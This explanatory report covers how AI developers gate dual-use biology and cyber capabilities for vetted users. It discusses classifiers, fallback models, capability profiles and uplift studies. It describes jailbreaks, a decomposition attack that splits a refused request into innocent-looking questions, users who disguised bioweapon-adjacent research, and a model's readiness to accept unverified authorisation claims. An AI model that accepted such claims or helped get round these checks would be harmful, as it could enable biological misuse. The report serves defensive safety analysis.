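# Switching an AI model's dual-use capabilities on for vetted users such as biosecurity laboratories

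## What a capability switch is and why a biosecurity laboratory needs one

A capability switch is any mechanism that lets an AI developer serve a model with a particular ability present for some users and absent for others. The abilities in question are dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful work. Anthropic's research post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, where what helps one researcher create a vaccine can help someone else design a deadly pathogen.

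Suppose a laboratory develops diagnostic tests for viral diseases. Its scientists want an AI model to help them find out why a test misses some strains of a virus, read sequence data from patient samples, and gather the scattered literature on an outbreak that began last month. These requests are routine for the laboratory, but the model's developer sees only text from an account, and some of the same help would be useful to a person who wants to cause an outbreak.

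Even a close reading of a request does not always show whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A sophisticated attacker can also make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Anthropic therefore set limits for the general public with a wide margin of safety. In August 2026, users of its general-use model, Claude Fable 5, still got answers from a less capable model when they asked about virology, toxicology or molecular design, and the company conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page on its scheme for vetted institutions, similarly acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers whose work is beneficial.

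The diagnostic laboratory needs a different configuration, which is the state in which the developer serves the model to a given user. To design one, the developer first needs a capability profile, a list of the capabilities that class of user should and should not have. This laboratory's profile would allow advanced virology and exclude help with breaking into computer networks.

### Where a model's virology comes from

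A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. During training, the developer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with what actually followed, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

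An AI model picks up facts about viruses along with everything else in its training text, without anyone entering them by hand. That text ranges from financial models to fan fiction, as Anthropic explains in a set of questions and answers from its Frontier Red Team, and it includes scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology. Ordinary training also spreads this knowledge through the whole network, so a developer cannot simply find the virology in the finished model and delete it.

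Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant and to teach the model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Refusal training alters the weights, but it changes how the model responds and leaves its underlying knowledge largely intact. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can therefore try to undo the refusals with a little more fine-tuning.

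Most developers also add classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and flag those in a restricted category. The service can then block the request or pass it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring together make up a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of wording or staging a request to get past them.

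### Three places for the switch

A developer can put the switch in the choice between separate models, in the safeguards around a single model, or in the weights.

With separate models, the developer trains one model on everything and another on data from which it has removed all advanced virology (data filtering). The laboratory gets the full model and the public gets the filtered one, which is strictly speaking a choice between two models more than a switch. The great advantage is that jailbreaking the public model yields little, because the model never learned the material. But every combination of capabilities needs its own training run, so four restricted domains would require sixteen runs. Anthropic regards even a second run as prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

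A simpler version of the same idea is to give vetted users the strongest model and everyone else an older or smaller one. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) object in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that this is too coarse, because a user gets either every capability the strong model has or a weaker model for every task, including the many unrelated to biology.

The capability switch in commercial use works by changing the safeguards around a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published safety assessment of the release, states that the two have the same weights. Fable 5 has additional classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 has relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from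 late 2026, also describes their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model, with Mythos 5.2 open only to organisations that have passed through a verification programme.

A laboratory that wins access under this arrangement receives the same model as the public, with fewer safeguards and no extra knowledge of virology. This makes the switch easy to build and adjust, since a developer can retrain a classifier in weeks without changing the main model. It also means that every copy of the model contains the restricted knowledge. Roland and colleagues note that safeguards of this kind are open to jailbreaks and need retuning for every release. A thief who took the weights could also run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state actor making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's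 biology capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

The remaining possibility is to build the switch into the weights. The leading example is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a training method that concentrates the model's knowledge of each dual-use domain in a separate, removable part of the model. After a single training run, the developer would delete the virology part from the public's copy and leave it in the laboratory's. If GRAM worked at full scale, it would offer much of the protection of a filtered model without requiring the developer to train a second one.

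GRAM exists only in research. Roland and colleagues tested it on models of up to 5 billion parameters (weights). They measured how well the models predicted text in each domain, which is only an indirect measure of how much the models could help a scientist. The method has not been applied to any of Anthropic's production models, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says it is "not sure it ever will be." Some dual-use knowledge may also overlap so heavily with ordinary biology that no method can separate the two cleanly, which would limit data filtering as much as GRAM.

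### Least privilege

Computer security has an old rule for situations like the laboratory's, called the principle of least privilege. Every user and program should have only the access its task requires. A payroll clerk's account, for example, can open the salary records but not the engineering drawings. This limits what a dishonest clerk could do, and equally what a thief could do with an honest clerk's password.

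For an AI model, the principle implies that passing a biosecurity check should unlock only biology. Anthropic planned its biology access this way. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said the biology programme would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, while cyber defenders who already had access would have the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Roland and colleagues want to build this separation into the model itself, so that it has advanced virology capabilities only when a vetted biosecurity laboratory uses it, and its general performance is the same for everyone.

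The analogy with the payroll clerk weakens because virology has no clear boundary. A permission either covers a salary file or does not, but a question about a diagnostic test can involve immunology, chemistry and statistics within a few sentences. A profile that covers too little will still block the kinds of requests that led the scientists to seek special access. Least privilege is a sensible aim when designing a configuration, but any switch available today will only approximate it.

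### How strong the evidence of danger is

The restriction hinders honest users, so it matters what it prevents. This is usually called uplift, meaning help towards causing serious harm beyond what a person could get from other sources, such as a search engine. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing novel weapons.

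Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it says this is hard to say with full confidence. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about both thresholds for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty" about CB-2.

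The June assessment drew partly on a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Independent graders scored the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

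This evidence is suggestive but thin. There were only six teams, all of them had the model, and the figure of 72.5 days is the graders' estimate, not the measured time of a comparison group. The teams also produced plans, which can fail in the laboratory. Anthropic's other trials with people were about as small. Five three-person teams worked on biological scenarios, and a chemical trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Automated tests could provide more data, but MCNAIR, in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from May 2026.

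A much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

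This result does not prove safety. So few people finished that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis devised afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (well over a doubling). People with AI also tended to get through more of the steps in each task, even when they did not finish. The models dated from mid-2025, a year before Mythos 5, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

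The result was very different for problems solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices with only the internet. On three of the four problem sets that experts had also answered, the novices with AI did better than the experts, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information out of the models despite the safeguards. The study did not test laboratory work. The two results are compatible if the models of 2025 were good at supplying answers but much less good at supplying the practical skill that laboratory work requires.

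There is also some evidence that people have tried to get AI help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with biological misuse among seven areas of harm. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report contains five case studies of dual-use biological research that could have aided weapons development, and the company banned accounts in response. A Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), noted some scepticism about the findings. Such attempts show demand for this help but not that it would have been enough to produce a weapon, and dual-use research could, by definition, have an innocent purpose.

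On present evidence, the case for restriction is stronger for capable, well-funded groups than for lone beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a trained scientist can spot a wrong answer and work out what to ask next, and a novice often cannot. In Anthropic's chemical evaluations, more expert users also got more out of the model. This makes a switch harder to design, because the diagnostic laboratory's staff are expert users too. If a vaccine researcher and an equally skilled weapons developer ask the same question, a classifier that reads only the question cannot distinguish them, so the model's developer has to find out who is asking.

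## Deciding what each configuration may do

Vetting a user helps only if the developer has already decided what that user may have. The developer records this decision in a capability profile, which divides a field such as biology into categories of help and marks each as open to all users, open to vetted users or closed to everyone. A laboratory's configuration includes the categories open to all users and whichever vetted-user categories its work requires.

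### Dividing a field into categories

Biology already has official lists, such as biosafety levels, which rank the precautions a laboratory must take with different organisms. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes building on such lists but notes that they usually sort whole organisms or compounds. That is too coarse for an AI model, because work with a single dangerous pathogen draws on several kinds of knowledge, including how to obtain, grow and purify it and how to run the specialised equipment. Wybitul proposes that experts estimate how often each kind of knowledge is used for harmless and harmful purposes, then give each kind its own risk level. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, has also proposed risk levels.

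In Wybitul's example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and knowledge of viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. Knowing which features of these proteins human antibodies recognise could help someone alter a virus to evade the immune system, though the certificate requirement may look harsh because the same knowledge belongs in an immunology course.

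The effect of verification on honest users also depends on what the model answered before. If the developer asks for verification only where the model would otherwise refuse, no honest user is worse off, since a scientist who declines the check gets the same refusal as before. Putting a previously open category behind a check does burden honest users. Wybitul estimates that this burden would be small in pathogen biology, because even a crude system that demanded verification for every pathogen question would affect only about 0.85% of queries. However, the paper is a conceptual proposal, and the estimate assumes that a developer can separate pathogen questions from the rest of biology. Anthropic could not do this when it launched Fable 5.

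### The line between dual-use work and weaponisation

Under its special access programme, OpenAI gives vetted institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but still blocks output associated with weaponisation or other acute risks. "More detailed" implies that the public can already get some help with the same topics. OpenAI does not define weaponisation on its help page, so an applicant cannot tell from the page whether a particular project would count.

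Cybersecurity has the same problem, and Anthropic has published a more explicit rule for it. Its support page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* distinguishes "prohibited use" from "high risk dual use". Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, are almost always malicious and have little or no legitimate defensive application. High-risk dual uses do have defensive applications. For example, defenders exploit software vulnerabilities to prove that the flaws are real. A security team can apply to have the dual-use block adjusted, but the ordinary application process does not cover prohibited uses.

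Anthropic lets all users do secure code review, patch known issues and search their own code for vulnerabilities without verification. A later version of its *Real-time cyber safeguards* page also divides verified users into three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access is for people who attack a client's systems with permission, and includes developing exploits. Specialized Access covers authorised testing of critical infrastructure and research into the highest-severity techniques.

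Anthropic's cybersecurity rule is based on how much legitimate work needs a given kind of help, and a developer could apply the same test to biology. Hardly any laboratory needs help preparing a pathogen for deliberate release, so such help belongs in the closed category. The answer is less clear in biodefence. A team testing protective masks may need to know how airborne particles carry a pathogen, and a weapons developer would want the same information.

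### What Fable 5 would not answer in June

A developer can over-block, which stops harmless requests, or under-block, which lets harmful ones through. Anthropic deliberately over-blocked when it launched Fable 5, stopping almost all biology queries. It later explained that it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

A small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows roughly how broad the block was. The testers put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, to Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, while the older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions included all 15 in high-school biology, among them one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how cells use the energy from electrons. The safeguards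 also blocked 11 of 15 questions in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. Questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security all got through.

The classifier blocked far more than dangerous material in the test, leaving 32 of the 45 questions on ordinary biology, chemistry and medicine unanswered. The testers also concluded that it blocked school biology more readily than virology. This is much less certain, because with only 15 questions per subject the difference could be chance. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the test.

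Anthropic's own testing suggested a much smaller problem, with Fable 5 handling 95% of cases without rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Both results can be right, because most users don't ask about biology. An average over all users doesn't show how often the few who work in biology are blocked, so a developer has to measure blocking separately for each field and each group of users to know whether a profile is too strict.

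Wrongly blocking a request can also deprive the user of more than one answer. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reported that some users' sessions stopped mid-task after harmless requests tripped the safeguards. A scientist using a model for a long analysis may lose the whole run to one false alarm.

### How Anthropic redrew its biology line

The biology classifier learns what to allow and what to flag from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Over several weeks in summer 2026, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier on them and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use content.

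The update Anthropic announced on 7 August opened up educational biology and many everyday health questions, such as how to interpret lab results or understand symptoms. It also let healthcare professionals get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. In Anthropic's own tests, the new classifier caused about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks than the old one.

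That is a large improvement for the public, but the figure covers only fallbacks. It does not show how many of the remaining 15 were mistakes, or whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests than the old one.

Anthropic places biology requests on a scale from clearly benign, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. It sets the classifier's boundary some way into the benign end, so the classifier also blocks some very likely harmless requests as a safety margin. The August rewrite narrowed this margin but still blocked dual-use requests. It helped patients with questions about blood tests a good deal, but probably did little for a laboratory asking why its test missed a strain of virus.

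When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, its next public model, in September, it said the safeguards were designed to block the same dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's. They produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports benchmark results in which Opus 5 completed the biology tasks where Fable 5.1's safeguards had intervened.

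The larger change was for vetted users. In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for its biology partners altogether. It now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives professionals "a refined set of safeguards more permissive for biology-related work". The newer wording suggests that some biology work remains blocked even for verified scientists, much as in OpenAI's programme.

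Scores for the latest models show roughly what the public configuration still lacks. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2, the public configuration, and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. It attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. It lists only the Mythos score for protein design, 85.1%, which suggests that this capability remains restricted for the public.

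### Harmful projects made of harmless requests

Under-blocking is harder to measure than over-blocking because the people who benefit from it do not complain. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report gives some examples. According to McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the cases included possible gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Users had bypassed regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their research.

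According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a scientist wanted help drafting a grant proposal for work that would genetically modify the chikungunya virus. Few people would think to list grant writing as a dangerous capability. Other requests reached Claude through a platform that served many life-science researchers, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. When one account carries requests from many people, even a well-designed profile can apply to people it wasn't meant for.

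Wybitul describes a more deliberate technique, the decomposition attack. The attacker splits a request that a model would refuse into a series of questions that each look like routine science. A developer can make this harder by closing more of the ordinary categories to unverified users, but that increases over-blocking. To reduce both missed attacks and over-blocking, the developer needs either a more accurate classifier or reliable information about the user.

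### Why finer categories are harder to run

A coarse profile would give the diagnostic laboratory all of advanced virology or none of it. Finer categories would let the developer enable sequence analysis without enabling methods for growing large amounts of virus. That would fit the laboratory's need much better and come closer to least privilege.

Each extra boundary also needs its own written rules and training examples, and experts will disagree about examples near the edge. Anthropic needed several weeks to redraw one boundary, between benign biology and everything else. Real requests also cross boundaries, as when a scientist asks in one message why a test failed on a virus and how to grow enough of the virus to check the answer.

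Errors can also accumulate across checks. Suppose a developer replaces one broad check with eight narrow ones, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. If the errors are independent, a user with all eight categories switched off would lose nearly 8% of their harmless requests. Each narrow check would have to be considerably more accurate than the broad one to keep the total from rising.

Testing is also difficult because the developer has to show, for every category, that the model provides the help only when that category is switched on. Existing biology tests were not built for this. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares three of them. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in textbook style. LAB-Bench covers general biology work, and some of its questions require the model to find errors planted in published protocols. Epoch AI considers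 the third, the Virology Capabilities Test, much more informative about real danger because it targets the practical know-how needed to create animal pathogens. A good score on any of these tests indicates a broad ability, so a developer that wanted to show that a configuration could analyse a virus's sequence but could not help grow the virus would probably have to write many of the questions itself.

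### Entanglement

Finer categories help only where restricted knowledge can be separated from ordinary knowledge. Overlap that prevents a clean separation is called entanglement. Chemistry offers some hope, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the ingredients of controlled compounds as well as the compounds themselves. Wybitul takes this as evidence that experts can sometimes break a danger into parts and control each one separately.

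Many examples from medicine do not divide so well. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic uses this example to show why a rule against toxicology would also block drug discovery. Gene therapy has a similar problem, because its developers use the shells of adeno-associated viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells and need to know how a genetic change will affect the way a shell assembles. According to pharmaphorum, Anthropic tested its models on this task and saw promise for gene therapy, but warned that the same ability "in the wrong hands, could enable the design of dangerous viruses".

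Wybitul accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. In such cases, whatever switching mechanism the developer uses, it has to either give the vetted group all the pieces or leave the group unable to do its job.

### Profiles for three users

The table below shows example profiles for three users: a member of the public, a hospital laboratory that diagnoses viral infections, and a group developing a live vaccine. The profiles do not reproduce any company's policy. Offensive cybersecurity is off in all three.

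| Kind of help | Public user | Diagnostic laboratory | Vaccine group |
|---|---|---|---|
| School biology, everyday health and clinical questions | On | On | On |
| How antibodies recognise viral surface proteins | Doubtful | On | On |
| Comparing virus sequences to repair a diagnostic test | Off | On | On |
| Predicting which mutations a test or vaccine would miss | Off | Doubtful | On |
| Growing and purifying dangerous viruses | Off | Doubtful | On |
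| Designing new proteins | Off | Off | On |
| Changing how well a virus spreads or causes disease | Off | Off | Doubtful |
| Preparing or releasing a pathogen as a weapon | Off | Off | Off |

Whether public users should have access to this category is doubtful because, in Wybitul's example, switching it off would stop a student from finding out how a flu vaccine works. A reasonable compromise is to follow OpenAI and divide the category by level of detail, so that everyone gets the textbook account and only vetted users get specifics about a particular dangerous virus. The classifier then has to judge how much detail is too much, which is harder than recognising a topic.

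Many of the diagnostic laboratory's tests look for a short stretch of a virus's genetic material and fail when that stretch mutates. The laboratory would like to know which mutations will defeat a test next, so that it can fix the test in advance. But the same list would show someone how to hide a virus from the test. There is a good case for switching this capability on, because the need is routine and escaping one test does not make a virus more infectious. Wybitul suggests that a developer could handle borderline outputs by keeping more detailed logs and reviewing the answer before the user sees it. That might work here, although a hospital in the middle of an outbreak would not want to wait long.

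Some hospital laboratories grow viruses from patient samples and others run only genetic tests, so not all of them need help growing viruses. Under the principle of least privilege, this category should be off by default, and the developer should turn it on for a laboratory that can show it does this work. The profile is then specific to one institution, so somebody has to review it when the institution's work changes.

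The vaccine group's doubtful cell is the hardest to decide. Many live vaccines contain a weakened form of the virus, so the group has to know which genetic changes weaken it. A weakened virus can sometimes regain its strength, and a responsible group has to find out how before it gives the vaccine to anyone. If the developer allowed questions about weakening a virus but blocked those about strengthening one, it would withhold knowledge that this safety research needs. A fixed setting for all vaccine groups would probably be wrong, and the developer would do better to keep the category off until a qualified person has read the plan for each project.

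## Switching the safeguards around an unchanged model

A developer can enforce its capability profiles without changing the model. Every account then uses the same weights, and only the checks between the model and the user differ. Anthropic has offered its most capable models this way since June 2026.

In April, Anthropic gave the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. It hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. The public version, Fable 5, arrived less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out. It came out together with the restricted Mythos 5. After an interruption over US export controls, Anthropic has replaced the pair twice.

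| Release | Public configuration | Vetted configuration | Public model's biology fallback at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable's strong safeguards made a release to all users possible. Anthropic priced both configurations the same in June and again in November, so a vetted laboratory pays nothing extra.

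Anthropic relaxes Mythos's life-science and cybersecurity safeguards through separate programmes, so a virologist and a security tester could both have Mythos 5.1 and get different help from it. An applicant therefore needs to ask which safeguards a programme changes. OpenAI has also taken a different approach in the life sciences, with a separately gated model called GPT-Rosalind.

### From request to answer

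Suppose a scientist at the diagnostic laboratory uploads virus sequences and asks why a test missed two strains. The service first checks the account's permissions. Anthropic lists "access controls for guard exemptions" among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. A guard here is a classifier, and an exemption stops it from applying to a particular account.

This permission has to come from outside the conversation, since anyone can type that they run a biosafety laboratory. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more ready than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A developer could in theory train the model itself to take a user's verified status into account. Wybitul expects this to be more opaque than a separate checking system and harder to change one part at a time.

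Anthropic has described its cybersecurity checks in the most detail, and they work in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. A separate language model then examines each flagged exchange, and the system combines the results from both stages to decide whether to block it.

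This division saves computing power. The probe uses activations that the main model produces anyway, so checking every request takes little extra computation, and the slower classifier runs only on the requests the probe flags. The classifier can then clear harmless requests that were flagged by mistake, but it can't catch dangerous ones the probe missed because it never receives them.

Anthropic trained the cybersecurity classifiers on harmful exchanges it had collected, variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which a model works through many steps on its own, because these make widespread abuse possible.

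The checks can also cover more than the user's question. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Opus 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory, files, search results and connected tools. If the biology checks are as broad, a folder of virology papers could trigger them even when the scientist only wants help formatting a table.

If the laboratory has a biology exemption, the relaxed safeguards should let the main model answer the question about the two strains. Without the exemption, the system will probably flag the request. It then either passes the request to a weaker model or applies a hard block, which ends the conversation.

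Classifiers can still flag vetted users' conversations. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 ran with every classifier except the cybersecurity ones and had no fallback model to take over, so a flagged conversation would stop. A laboratory with similar settings would have fewer conversations flagged than the public does, but each flag would be more disruptive.

### What fallback withholds

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was a far better experience than a refusal. Users see a message when the weaker model answers instead. Scientists need this message because how far they can trust a result depends on which model produced it.

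With fallback, a member of the public who asks about a virus may still get an answer when the relevant capability is switched off in their profile, but it comes from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous. The protection therefore depends on how much less capable the fallback model is in the restricted field.

The difference is large in cybersecurity. Anthropic's classifiers fired consistently in its capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, the model it falls back to in that field. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 98.0% of trials, while Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, did so in 52.4%.

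The difference is much smaller for at least one kind of virology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which Epoch AI considers one of the more informative measures of danger, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, Opus 5 scored 0.55, and the average expert scored 0.221. The user probably loses little if the public model passes a short virology question to Opus 5.

The fallback is still useful, because Opus 5 has its own refusal training and Anthropic has long used classifiers against a narrow set of bioweapons queries on its models. The stronger model may also have a larger advantage in long research projects than in answering questions. But the two scores are close enough that a developer should choose a fallback by testing it in the restricted field rather than by its overall rank.

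Choosing a fallback model gets harder as ordinary models improve. On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic reports 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, higher than the 79.1% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had made Opus 5.5 the unrestricted fallback, it would have given the public more of this capability than it had previously reserved for vetted users. Fable 5.2 instead passes biology requests to the older Opus 5.

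Anthropic tested the whole system, including its classifiers and fallbacks, for alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developer intends. Fallback made results slightly worse on several measures because the replacement model was less well aligned than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic notes that the replacement is also less capable of giving dangerous help.

### What the restricted user loses

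The best published comparison of the two configurations is still Anthropic's own. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

A gap of 0.7 percentage points is much smaller than the differences between models. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the same benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%. A scientist whose work rarely touches a restricted field would benefit far more from moving to the newest public model than from passing a verification check.

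The average could badly understate the effect on a virologist. Suppose that 2% of the tasks involved restricted biology, and that the fallback model failed a third of these where the main model would have succeeded. The overall score would fall by about 0.7 points, the same as the published gap, but a user who worked only on such tasks would lose a third of their results. Anthropic has not published the breakdown needed to check whether the real figures are similar.

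Judging by the blocking figures, the loss in biology still seems considerable. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, it produced about 40% fewer biology blocks and about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the comparison. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, noted that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available when it was published. The research firm Artificial Analysis had ranked Fable 5 first on its general index, but with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. To learn what vetted access would add to its work, a laboratory will probably have to run the same tasks on both configurations after it is admitted. A trial period would let it do so before committing to a programme's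 conditions.

### A credential for each kind of answer

Anthropic's exemptions relax the safeguards for a whole field. Wybitul's 2025 framework would instead control access to each answer separately and withhold dual-use content by default.

As the model writes, a classifier would sort its output into a category, and the system would check whether the user holds the matching credential. A student who asked about viral surface proteins would get a message naming the required certificate, while a vaccine researcher who had already supplied it would get an answer to the same question.

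Checking the answer helps the diagnostic laboratory because only the answer shows how sensitive the material is. The question "Why did our test miss this strain?" could lead to a textbook explanation of mutation or to a list of specific changes that hide a virus from the test. The drawback is that the system must either interrupt the model partway through its answer or hold back text until the check has finished.

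Wybitul also suggests that the system could refuse when its classifier is confident that content belongs to a restricted category, and use milder measures when the classifier is less confident. It could also set tighter limits for a user who repeatedly asks for restricted material.

Wybitul considers external classifiers, such as those Anthropic uses, the most practical way to build this. But he says they are sometimes less capable than the main model because they must run without slowing it down. A classifier may then fail to recognise material that the main model understands, and attackers can exploit this.

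He therefore proposes putting the detector inside the model. Knowledge of virology would sit in a small expert module, which the model would activate whenever a request required that knowledge. An outside mechanism would detect the activation, check the user's credentials and block the answer if they were missing. An attacker could try to keep the module inactive to avoid detection, but would then lose access to the virology knowledge.

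Wybitul would build such modules by combining unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model, with gradient routing, which lets each kind of training text update only chosen parts of the weights. He describes the method as entirely theoretical. It depends on confining nearly all the virology to the module. If enough of it remained elsewhere in the model, an attacker could get a useful answer without setting off the alarm.

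Anthropic's probe already partly answers his objection, because it reads the main model's own activations and can therefore use information the larger model has extracted from a request. But the probe only monitors the model's knowledge, which is spread through the rest of the network. An attacker who gets past the probe can still access all of it. Wybitul's module is meant to solve this problem.

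His design would not stop someone who stole the weights from using the module, however, because the module stays in the copy that serves every user and the credential check runs outside that copy.

### Quick to change and easy to reuse

The main advantage of external safeguards is that a developer can correct them while the model is in use, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its biology classifier in August. If Anthropic had instead left the biology material out of the model's training, it would have needed another training run to add it.

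The method also works on models designed without a switch in mind. Security teams can apply through one programme for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic can also set different limits for different models. For example, it does not apply a fallback to biology questions on Opus 5, because it considers that model less dangerous in biology.

A developer can offer a restricted capability through a product that does only one job. Companies with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities, without joining the Cyber Verification Program. The tool suggests fixes for a person to review, so customers benefit from the restricted model without open-ended access to it.

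A similar product might suit the diagnostic laboratory. A tool that accepted virus sequences and returned a repaired test would need a much narrower profile than a general research assistant. It would still need careful checks, because information about which mutations make a test fail is sensitive in any form.

Changing safeguards quickly also means testing them often. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's despite producing about 55% fewer blocks overall, but counting blocks cannot confirm that they are as robust.

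### When a classifier misses

The restricted knowledge stays in the weights, so a request that gets past the safeguards reaches the full model. Anthropic rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the method. By the September release, it had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

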